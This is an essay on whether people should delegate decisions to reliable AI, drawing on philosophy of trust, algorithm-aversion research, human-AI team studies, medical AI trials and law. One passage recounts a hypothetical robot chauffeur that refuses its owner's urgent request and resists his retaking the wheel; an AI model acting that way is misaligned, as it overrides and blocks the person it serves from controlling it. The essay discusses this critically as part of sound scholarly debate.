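# Should we want to trust AI with decisions, even when it is reliable?

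## What the question asks, and what it sets aside

Researchers in psychology, computer science, philosophy and law study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this research is about whether people trust a system as much as its performance warrants, and how designers can help them do so. Philosophers have also raised a question that remains even when trust matches performance. If an AI system decides at least as well as the best available person, and its users know this, is it a good thing for them to hand over the decision? Some think it obviously is, since nobody should prefer a worse decision to a better one. Others hold that people lose something when they stop deciding, or that they owe it to one another to decide certain matters themselves, even if the machine is reliable.

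In an invented case, a clinic uses a program that picks drug treatments for patients with a chronic illness. The program picks the best available treatment in 90 cases out of 100, and the clinic's most experienced doctor does so in 80. Everyone involved knows both figures. The doctor doesn't think the program is infallible, and she doesn't dismiss it after one bad result. Her patients expect about one poor choice in ten. They all understand how reliable the program is, but the clinic must still decide whether to let it prescribe, keep the doctor in charge and accept somewhat worse prescriptions, or leave the choice to each patient. The two figures alone don't determine which arrangement they should want.

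Engineers and psychologists who study automation would call the trust in this clinic calibrated, meaning it matches what the system can do. John Lee and Katrina See did much to popularize the term in a 2004 review of trust in automation. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, describe the two ways trust can be miscalibrated: overtrust, where a person follows the system although it is wrong, and disuse, where a person ignores it although it is right. Calibration is a standard for expectations and for the reliance that goes with them. Someone whose trust is calibrated can still ask whether to rely on the system at all, just as she can know exactly how good a taxi driver is and prefer to drive herself.

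Real users often fall short of the standard. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked through grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI assistant whose accuracy was fixed separately for each task. Participants carried their expectations from one task into the next: those who ended one task with a belief ten points higher tended to start the next with a belief three to four points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The clinic's well-informed staff are therefore an idealisation. So is the program, because its reliability (being right at least as often as the best available human on the task in question) is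 stipulated. Current systems vary in accuracy from task to task, as Biswas and colleagues stress, and are that reliable only on some. Those debating the question accept both idealisations for the sake of argument, to find out what they still disagree about.

### A rope or a hand

In ordinary speech, people use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, and part of the dispute over AI is about which word applies. The philosopher Richard Holton distinguished them with an example that Giubilini applies to AI on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. A climber can get to the top of a rock by using a rope or by taking a companion's hand. Even if she thinks the two are equally reliable, she has a reason to take the hand that she doesn't have for the rope, because only taking the hand involves trusting somebody. If the companion offers a hand and then makes no effort to pull, she will feel let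 down in a way she would not if the rope failed.

Reliance is broader than trust. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on something to behave in a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. People rely on seat belts, heating systems and other people's habits in this way. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* presents much of the dispute about the nature of trust as a dispute over what that factor is.

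The modern discussion goes back to 1986, when Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* proposed that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on another person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on any goodwill toward them. Someone who trusts accepts that the other person could do harm and expects that they won't. Trust therefore exposes people to a distinct kind of injury. Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many later writers dropped the second half of the phrase and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. For Baier, trust also gives the other person discretion, within limits that both sides normally understand. A babysitter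 who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded those limits, even if she meant well. This matters for machines because anyone who hands over a decision also hands over discretion.

Goodwill has not worked well as the extra factor. Patients can trust a doctor for her professionalism without supposing that she feels any goodwill toward them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones suggests instead that a trustworthy person takes the fact that others are counting on her to do something as a reason to do it, and Katherine Hawley that trust is reliance on someone to keep a commitment. On all these accounts, the trusted party must be someone who can care, respond or commit.

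Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On his account, trust requires confidence in the other party, belief in its competence, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and that the other party act from goodwill or a sense of what it owes the truster. People can have confidence in an AI system and be vulnerable to it, and the system can be competent. But it cannot betray them, because it is not moved by their dependence and nobody can hold it responsible. AI does fully meet the conditions of what Ryan calls the rational account, on which trust is simply a prediction that the other party will perform. Ryan replies that this account mistakes reliance for trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his conduct and plan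 around it, but they still have no reason to call him trustworthy. Ryan was writing about narrow systems built for one kind of task. Systems have since become much more general, but that does not by itself weaken his argument, which rests on feeling and responsibility.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks philosophers have looked at only one kind of trust. A novice climber who tests her rope, worries about it and keeps telling herself that it will hold is relying on it with her life, but she does not yet trust it. An experienced climber on the same rope trusts it, giving it no thought and attending to the rock. To trust something in this sense is to be disposed both to accept immediately that it will do its job and to deflect questions about whether it will. This trust comes in degrees, and strong enough reasons can break it. After another car hit his head-on, Nguyen relied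 on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but he could no longer avoid thinking about those drivers. People can also trust an online calendar or a search engine in this way. Nguyen presents this as an additional form of trust, alongside those that can only be directed at people, and he does not claim that a rope deserves moral criticism when it snaps.

In one of Nguyen's examples, a scientist studies how fallible human memory is and admits that her own is no exception, but she still acts without a second thought on her memory of what she had for breakfast or when her doctor's appointment is. She trusts her memory, in Nguyen's sense, because she does not question the particular things she remembers. The clinic's doctor could be in the same position. She could know the program's error rate, help audit it every year, and have calibrated trust in the system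 as a whole, yet still sign each prescription without wondering whether it is among the ten in a hundred.

### Putting "rely" for "trust"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind such remarks. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations to whoever trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view they are not untrustworthy either, because neither word applies to them, just as colour words do not apply to numbers.

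Even if the argument is sound, the manager of the clinic could accept it, change the notice from "trustworthy AI" to "reliable AI", and leave the program prescribing as before. We can therefore test any objection to trusting AI by replacing "trust" with "rely on" and checking whether the objection still holds.

This report sets aside objections that would disappear if we spoke of relying on AI instead of trusting it. These include the charge that trusting AI is a category mistake, and the complaint that talk of trust leads people to treat machines as persons, so far as the word itself causes the harm. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light although its owner's wife needs to get to hospital, and that resists when the owner tries to take the wheel. Tavani and Ryan, who discusses the story, agree that the owner may feel disappointed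 by the robot but not betrayed. That point is about which emotion is fitting. The owner's inability to get the wheel back remains relevant, because it would trouble him just as much if he had only ever claimed to rely on the car.

Concerns about responsibility are partly relevant to this question. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy lets makers and operators shift the blame on to their product, and different wording might fix that. But it would not answer a deeper claim by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan rejects this claim. He says it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision, and that firms are responsible for the harm their products do. This seems right about who should pay and take the blame. It is less clear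 that a firm's liability gives a patient what she would get from a doctor who could tell her why he chose this drug for her.

Nguyen's kind of trust passes the test easily because it doesn't depend on the machine having a character. If people stop questioning whatever they come to depend on, that is a fact about people, and they have to ask whether they mind. Holton's extra reason for taking the hand also passes, because it concerns what goes on between two people and holds even when the rope and the hand are equally safe. If the rope were a little safer, the climber would have to weigh that safety against Holton's reason, and much of the argument about reliable AI has this form.

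### How much moves, and whose decision it is

A person can consult an AI system about a decision, defer to it, or delegate the decision to it. The clinic's doctor consults the program if she reads its suggestion as she would a textbook and then makes up her own mind. She defers to it if she prescribes the drug because the program picked it. The clinic delegates if the program's choice goes to the pharmacy and takes effect without a fresh human judgement. Biswas and colleagues similarly distinguish consultation, in which the user keeps full control of the final decision, from delegation, but they count letting an AI's answer stand without revision as delegation. Deference is a separate category here because a doctor who defers can still reject the program's next choice, and her patient knows whom to ask, whereas under delegation there may be nobody who looked at the case.

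A doctor who starts by consulting the program, and finds it right month after month, may slide into the unquestioning attitude and begin deferring to it without ever deciding to. The distinction also matters when weighing objections, because a good argument against letting the program prescribe on its own may not be an argument against reading its suggestions.

It also matters whose life the decision concerns. A patient who lets the program choose her own drug gives up some control over her life, and her reasons for keeping that control will concern autonomy, roughly governing one's life by one's own values. A doctor who lets the program choose for a patient gives up no control over the doctor's own life, and any complaint the patient has is about how someone else has treated her. A health ministry that adopts the program for a whole country acts for millions of people who disagree with one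 another and mostly cannot opt out, which raises questions of authority that a patient choosing for herself never faces. Someone could consistently hold that adults may hand their private choices to any machine they like but that a court may not do the same with a defendant's sentence.

Wanting a good decision is different from wanting to be the one who makes it. A program might name babies and, on average, pick names that the children grow up to like better than the ones their parents would have picked. Many parents would turn it down even if they accepted the statistics, because they want to name their child themselves. This is an example of the value of deciding, which is whatever worth there is in making a decision oneself, apart from how good the resulting choice is. A doctor who overrides the clinic's program because she suspects that it has missed her patient's kidney trouble is instead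 making a claim about accuracy, and the clinic can check its records to find out whether doctors who override for such reasons tend to be right.

Some benefits are hard to classify as part of either the value of deciding or the quality of the decision. For example, a doctor who keeps making decisions keeps her skill, which may improve someone's treatment ten years later. That benefit belongs with the value of deciding, because it comes from her making the decision and not from the quality of today's prescription. Anyone adding up the consequences should count it only once.

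### Weizenbaum, trustworthy AI and the case for distrust

The question is much older than the AI systems that now make it pressing. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back on them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, including the work of judges and psychiatrists, even if computers can do them. A critic who says that machines will never manage some task may be proved wrong by a later machine. Weizenbaum's claim avoids this risk because it does not depend on what computers can do, but it needs a reason other than inability, and he did not always give one. For example, he wrote that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody knows how to make computers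 wise, which is again an argument about what computers cannot do.

European policy took a different approach. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which, as Zanotti and colleagues note, inspired the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, safe and dependable operation, protection of personal data, transparency about how the system works, fair treatment of different groups, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for what the system does.

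According to Ryan, the group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as its makers and the institutions around it, but conceded that people do not usually ascribe trustworthiness to machines.

Much research also aims to raise trust in AI. Peters and Visser say that studies of explainable AI, which develops methods for showing users how a system reached its output, commonly assume that explanations will raise trust. In experiments, explanations have sometimes raised trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. One possible reason is that a good explanation sometimes exposes a fault in the system. Trust should then fall, but researchers who treat more trust as the goal would have to record that as a failure.

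Zanotti and colleagues defend the term "trustworthy AI". They distinguish trust in AI systems from trust between people, though they hold that the two notions share a core. They use the term to cover the ethics of how people design and use a system, which performance measures leave out. This is a fair answer to Metzinger, but it doesn't settle whether the clinic should give the decision to a program with all the right properties.

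Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*. They observe that lists of requirements like the European one grew longer after researchers found, for example, that the accuracy of face recognition varied with gender and skin colour. That objection is still about reliability, since a system that fails one group is not reliable for that group, even if it performs well on average. But Paaßen and colleagues think people can reasonably distrust a system that passes every test on the list. Their example is a program that estimates a person's future risk of illness. Independent agencies have certified it, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. The customer may reasonably distrust it because the insurer would profit from overestimates (even if the program makes none), because she has too little insight into how the score is produced,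 or because no machine should make such a decision. They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance toward a particular use of AI in a particular setting, partly reasoned and partly felt.

They add a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann between risk, which people take on by deciding, and danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the score, but the customer faces a danger because she had no part in that decision. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so on his terms it makes no sense to expect her to trust the score. The distinction between deciding for oneself and deciding about others therefore also matters for campaigns to increase trust in AI, which may be aimed at people who have nothing to decide.

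Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that distrust can keep useful systems out of use, and that an institution cannot wait indefinitely for everyone to feel at ease. They also acknowledge that many people lack the knowledge to distrust well, and that others have to follow the system's results anyway because an employer or a welfare office requires it. They argue that past discrimination, data theft and surveillance justify some delay. They may be right, but their proposal is conceptual and includes no measure for telling healthy distrust from ordinary unease. They require only that healthy distrust rest on some knowledge, reasoning or at least intuition about the world, and that requirement is easy to meet.

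The insurance case also draws much of its force from a conflict of interest. Even a perfectly accurate score may serve the insurer at the customer's expense, and she would have the same grievance if a human actuary had calculated it. Nobody in the clinic gains from a bad prescription, and the patients know how often the program is right, though perhaps not why. The only objection that applies equally to the clinic is that a machine should not be making the decision at all. Paaßen and colleagues mention this claim, which is also Weizenbaum's, only in passing, and it still needs an argument.

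## The case for giving decisions to whoever decides best

If the clinic lets the program prescribe, ten more patients in every hundred get the best available drug. Anyone who sides with Weizenbaum owes those ten a reason. The argument for handing over the decision has four steps:

1. Wrong decisions harm people.
2. On the task in question, the machine makes fewer wrong decisions than any available person, including a person who uses the machine as an adviser.
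3. Letting the machine decide costs nothing else of equal weight.
4. Therefore the machine should decide.

Hardly anyone denies that wrong decisions harm people, and experiments can test whether a machine makes fewer of them. But measuring accuracy can't settle whether people lose something equally important when a machine decides, because that depends on what matters. The clause about advisers is included because a doctor who consults the program might decide better than either would alone. The pair would then be the best decision-maker, even if the program is reliable.

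### Prejudice against machines

Several legal scholars defend the argument by asking why people resist its conclusion. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) use "algorithm aversion" mainly to mean preferring a human forecaster or decision-maker even though an algorithm generally does better. They accept that preferring a human may be sensible when people do better, or when nobody knows which does better. When the algorithm does better, they think this preference "appears to be a serious mistake", and they ask why anyone would reject an algorithm that would save a large number of lives.

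They trace the aversion to several causes. People forgive a human error more readily than an algorithm's, don't know why algorithms perform well, and believe that experts have knowledge no algorithm uses. They also want to stay in control, and some have moral or emotional qualms about being judged by a machine. Better information should correct the mistakes about performance, but someone who wants control may know all the figures and still want it.

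In *Robophobia*, Woods calls resistance to algorithms a harmful bias. He thinks the crucial question about an algorithm, even a flawed one, is whether it outperforms the current method. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even when told that the human was less effective. He also notes that Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, but announced no change of policy over the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in the state in 2018. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because Uber's few cars covered a tiny share of the miles, and the comparison Woods himself recommends would need deaths per mile. He does give a rate for Tesla, which reported one crash for every 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, against one for every 492,000 miles on American roads generally. But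 the Tesla figure comes from the company itself and covers cars with a person at the wheel, so it measures how safely people drive with a machine's help.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, applies this argument to legislation. She observes that the higher the stakes, the more lawmakers insist on a human in the process, even where automation has the better record. She proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, wherever it outperforms people. She and Cary Coglianese apply the idea to government agencies as well. She thinks the law should sometimes forbid human intervention altogether. One of her examples is a 2023 California bill that would have required a safety driver in every self-driving truck. The governor vetoed it, and Lobel approves, partly because a trucker able to override the system could make the road less safe. She also points to aviation rules that let planes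 fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot. The pilots are still on board, though, so this precedent is better support for limiting when people may intervene than for removing them.

Lobel asks regulators to compare people and machines on more than accuracy. Her list includes how many people each can serve, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can trace its failures, how fast it improves, and who is liable. This is a fairer test than asking whether a machine is free of faults, and people may sometimes do better on it.

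### From statistical tables to language models

The evidence that machines can judge better than experts is older than modern AI. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a patient would do. In clinical prediction an expert relies on training and intuition, and in statistical prediction someone applies a formula or table to the recorded facts. Meehl argued that the formula had the advantage, and Woods reports that large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since supported him. In the best known, from 2000, William Grove and colleagues found that statistical methods did better on average, though in many studies the two performed about equally well. Doctors mostly kept trusting their intuition. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg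 should ignore the prediction.

Meehl's formulas worked only on facts that somebody had already turned into numbers, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read the notes themselves. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared two of OpenAI's models with doctors in six experiments. In one, a model called o1 and two experienced physicians listed likely diagnoses for 76 randomly selected emergency cases from a Boston hospital, using the record as it stood at arrival, at examination by the emergency doctor, and at admission. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told which were the model's, and they could rarely tell. On arrival, the model's list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1 per cent of cases, against 55.3 and 50.0 per cent for the two doctors. By admission,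 the model had reached 81.6 per cent and the better doctor 78.9, so most of its lead had gone once more information was available.

In another experiment, o1-preview, an early version of the same model, had a median score of 89 per cent on questions about how to manage five written cases. In an earlier study of the same cases, doctors with their usual reference works scored 34 per cent, and doctors who could also use the older model GPT-4 scored 41 per cent.

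These differences are large, but not all of them concern the errors that do most harm. In another set of cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list, and o1-preview had no significant advantage over doctors. The emergency experiment also tested second opinions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release's reference to emergency room decisions, because the model had neither decided in real time nor managed a patient. Brodeur and colleagues agree that emergency staff often have to decide whom to treat first and where to send them, which is different from naming the disease. Their 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published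 title omits "superhuman". Newer models have long since replaced the two they tested, so current systems may well do better on written cases, but the study did not test how well a model would do with a patient in front of it.

### When the doctor can overrule the machine

A natural compromise is to have the program recommend a decision and let the doctor make the final one. Some invented figures show when this helps. Suppose a program and a doctor each judge 10,000 cases with only two options, such as admitting a patient or sending her home. Working alone, the doctor gets 1,000 cases wrong and the program gets 600 wrong. The clinic then lets the doctor overrule the program, which she does 1,000 times, rightly in 200 cases and wrongly in 800.

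With two options, whenever the doctor and the program disagree, exactly one of them is right. Each correct override therefore removes one of the program's errors, and each mistaken override adds a new one. The total becomes 600 − 200 + 800 = 1,200 errors, which is twice as many as the program makes alone and more than the doctor makes alone. In general, if the program makes *E* errors and the doctor overrules it *k* times, being right in a share *r* of them, the number of errors is

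*E* − *rk* + (1 − *r*)*k* = *E* + *k*(1 − 2*r*).

This is smaller than *E* only if *r* is greater than one half. Overriding helps only if more than half the overrides are right.

The formula depends on how well the doctor chooses the cases in which to step in, not on her overall record. Suppose that, judging alone, she would disagree with the program in 1,200 cases and be right in 400 of them, which fits the totals, since 600 − 400 + 800 = 1,000. If she overruled it at every disagreement, she would reproduce her own 1,000 errors. If she overruled it in 1,000 of the disagreements chosen at random, she would be right in about 333, leaving about 933 errors. To reach 1,200 errors with the same number of overrulings, she would have to do worse than chance, giving way in only 200 disagreements, all of them cases where she would have been right. But if she stepped in only 300 times and was right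 in 200 of those, the errors would fall to 500, fewer than either the doctor or the program would make alone. A doctor who errs more often than the program must be wrong in most of their disagreements, so she can improve on it only by being selective.

The rule can be too strict in two situations. When there are more than two options, such as a choice among several drugs, the doctor and the program may both be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the number of errors. Overriding then helps if the doctor is right more often than the program in the cases where she overrules it, even if she is right in fewer than half of them. Some errors also do more harm than others. If missing a heart attack is ten times as bad as ordering a needless test, a doctor who overrules the program to order the test does good on balance as long as she is right more than one time in eleven.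 A hospital that counts all errors equally could forbid overrides that protect its patients.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

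Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. When people overrode the AI, they spoiled four more answers per hundred reviews than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, which is what the override rule would lead us to expect.

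Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using an almost entirely new set of studies. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only the 54 experiments that tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its ability, since luck is part of any high score. Some errors may also remain, because the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, the results agree with those from the earlier, almost entirely separate set of studies.

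The medical trials fit the pattern. *Nature Medicine* published a comparison in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, and three of the studies it covers tested all three arrangements:

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
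| Right diagnosis among ten, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors did better with the AI than without it in each study, but never better than the AI alone. In the treatment study, the difference between doctors with AI and AI alone was negligible, so adding a doctor does not always reduce accuracy much.

Another way to combine a person and a machine is to give each a different part of the work. In the newer analysis, dividing the work this way was associated with better results relative to the better performer alone. The finding is exploratory and doesn't show that the division caused the improvement. But it suggests that some of the losses come from having a person re-decide what the machine has already decided, and would not arise if the person did a different part of the work.

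### Medicine without the doctor

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, applies the argument to doctors. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla think AI alone is likely to give better care than either doctors or doctors with AI in five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They reject the common view that AI-only care will be a cheap substitute for a doctor who uses AI. They say a doctor who stays on to correct the AI's errors will probably make the results worse. By 2030, they expect AI to be ready to work by itself in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows.

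Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, although the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The article also cites the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. To explain such results, it points to algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts, and the risk that doctors who rely on AI will lose their skills. One piece of evidence came from real treatment, a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin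 with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care.

The authors acknowledge that most of the other evidence comes from simulations. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, even though newer models have also replaced the ones behind their own figures. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because if an old model beat doctors, its successors probably would too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about them. But anyone who reasons this way can discount each unfavourable result as soon as a new model appears, so only trials of current models could count against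 the claim.

Two of the essay's four authors stand to gain if its claim is true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interests are a reason to check which studies the essay counts and which it leaves out, but not to doubt the work of Vaccaro and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the essay. The larger difficulty is applying their averages to a particular clinic, because results differed so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any single case. A hospital would have to measure its own doctors' overrides before deciding to stop them.

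The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest in the outcome, answered in the same week with a framework that keeps physicians at the centre of care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room. Woods would say this appeals to the bias he is complaining about, and it isn't evidence about whether doctors or AI models handle chest pain better. Whyte makes a better point when he doubts that performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. The framework lists human connection among a physician's lasting responsibilities, and a patient might indeed want someone to sit with her and explain. But a doctor could do that and leave the diagnosis to the machine, so Whyte still needs to explain why the person who comforts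 her must also make the decision.

Research on the quality of care suggests a different reply. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji points out that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps in care and have often found that patients did no better. He reports that in a recent randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. Clinicians stayed in charge in that trial, so it doesn't refute the claim about AI alone, and Emanuel and his co-authors could even cite it as another case where pairing clinicians with AI disappointed. Ranji's point is that care should be measured by patients' health. Taking a full history and following a guideline are valuable because they tend to improve it, and no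 one has yet shown that patients are healthier when a machine does these things better.

### Whether a doctor may decline

Some legal scholars have predicted that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use demonstrably superior machines. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor who doesn't follow such a machine is not automatically negligent. Negligence depends on whether she acted reasonably, not on whether she chose correctly. Since the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor has generally met the standard if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, though since *Bolitho* in 1997 a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. Doctors who ignore a better program are therefore protected as long as enough responsible colleagues do the same and can give a defensible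 reason.

Berz thinks doctors have a duty to use or follow AI only when institutions have validated the system and doctors have enough information to judge both the system as a whole and its particular recommendations. She argues that statistics alone aren't enough, because a system that does better overall may do systematically worse for a minority, and a doctor who can't see how it reached its output can't tell whether her patient belongs to that minority. Her conditions also leave room for the law to change. English courts already expect an explanation from a doctor who departs from established guidance, so if official guidelines came to recommend a particular program, a doctor who overruled it would probably have to justify her decision.

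None of this refutes the accuracy argument, because whether a doctor is to blame for an override is a separate question from whether policy should allow it. The doctor in the invented example may have had a respectable reason for each of her 1,000 overrides, and a court might excuse every one, but the arrangement that allowed them would still have doubled the errors. Lobel could accept everything Berz says about the individual doctor and still place the duty to automate on the hospital.

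### Right by whose measure

To count errors, someone must first decide what an error is. This may be fairly easy for a diagnosis, since later tests often show what the patient had. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that many decisions about people can't be checked against a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed the crime, but how long his sentence should be depends on what punishment is for, and people disagree about that. A program may predict whether he will offend again, but it can't settle how much the prediction should matter. Even the prediction is hard to check. If a judge imprisons a man because a program rates him dangerous, nobody learns what he would have done if he had stayed free, and what he does after his release is partly a result of prison.

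Solove and Matsumi direct this against what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which infers that machines are better at deciding because human judgement has many faults. They accept that people are biased, slow and inconsistent, but argue that a machine may do well mainly on what someone has been able to quantify. Its success can then shift attention from the purpose of a decision to whatever the machine measures. They also think that a consistent machine can do more harm than inconsistent people, because those harmed by a bias that affects every decision cannot turn to a decision-maker without it. They are sceptical of combining people and machines too, for reasons similar to those in the override example.

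Part of their case rests on the claim that algorithms cannot at present take account of emotion, morality or values. A later system might prove this wrong, as it might some of Weizenbaum's arguments. The point about the answer key would still hold, since a more capable system would still need a standard of success, and it also applies to the medical evidence. Brodeur and colleagues scored decisions about treatment against guides drawn up with 25 medical experts, so a score of 89 per cent means close agreement with the experts' view of good management. The *JAMA* essay refers to prescribing in line with guidelines. Those are reasonable standards, but a patient who would rather avoid nausea than gain a few months of life may be right to want a drug that the guideline ranks second.

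A defender of the argument can reply that if nobody can say which criminal sentence is correct, nobody can say that judges get it right more often than a program, and judges' inconsistency is still a flaw. The defender can also divide the work, letting people set the goals and the machine find the best way to reach them. This fits Sunstein and Gaffe's definition of good performance, which refers to a specified goal. The division works well when the goal is to find a tumour or win at chess. But when the goals themselves conflict, as Solove and Matsumi say they do in university admissions, much of the decision is weighing them, and people still have to do that hardest part themselves if they hand over the rest. So the second premise holds only where people agree on what counts as success and can check whether the machine achieves it, which is true of many diagnoses but few criminal sentences.

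### What the accuracy argument leaves open

Where the condition is met, an opponent of delegation has to deny the third premise, that letting the machine decide sacrifices nothing else of equal importance. Any objection that would hold even against a perfectly accurate machine is an objection to this premise. Someone may believe that patients should govern their own treatment, or that defendants are owed a human judge, without being mistaken about error rates.

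The literature on algorithm aversion tends to overlook good reasons for preferring a less accurate judge. Sunstein and Gaffe give naming children as an example of a task that people think unsuitable for algorithms, and group it with misplaced confidence in doctors' diagnoses and the habit of sticking with what is familiar. But parents who turn down the better-liked names may not have made an error. When a patient pays extra for a human provider she knows to be less effective, she may be prejudiced or she may have good reason to want what she is buying, and the experiments Woods describes can't show which. Woods grants that some patients feel doctors treat them with dignity, and that keeping human doctors might benefit these patients overall. Sunstein and Gaffe likewise grant that the costs and benefits of algorithms may go beyond accuracy. Given these concessions, preferring the less accurate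 judge does not prove that someone is irrational.

The concession doesn't defeat the argument, because the premise is only that the loss is smaller than the gain. Someone who wants the clinic's doctor to keep prescribing has to say what would be lost if the doctor stopped, and show that keeping it is worth more than better treatment for those ten patients, and to whom. This is harder when the doctor benefits from deciding and the patients are the ones harmed by the errors.

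Lobel's proposals depend on the premise to different degrees. If patients have a right to demand the program, each can judge whether she would miss having a doctor decide, and those who would can refuse it. A law that forbade doctors to intervene would take that choice away. To justify it, Lobel would have to show either that no patient loses anything worth as much as the extra accuracy, or that the state may make that choice for patients.

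## When a better judge's verdict should replace one's own

Legal philosophers were asking when a person should act on somebody else's judgement long before machines were good enough for the question to apply to them. The most influential answer comes from Joseph Raz, who was writing mainly about governments and their laws. Like the accuracy argument, his answer is that people should follow a judge who will bring them closer to what they have reason to do. But he makes an exception for decisions that people should make themselves, even if they would decide less well.

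### Raz's service conception

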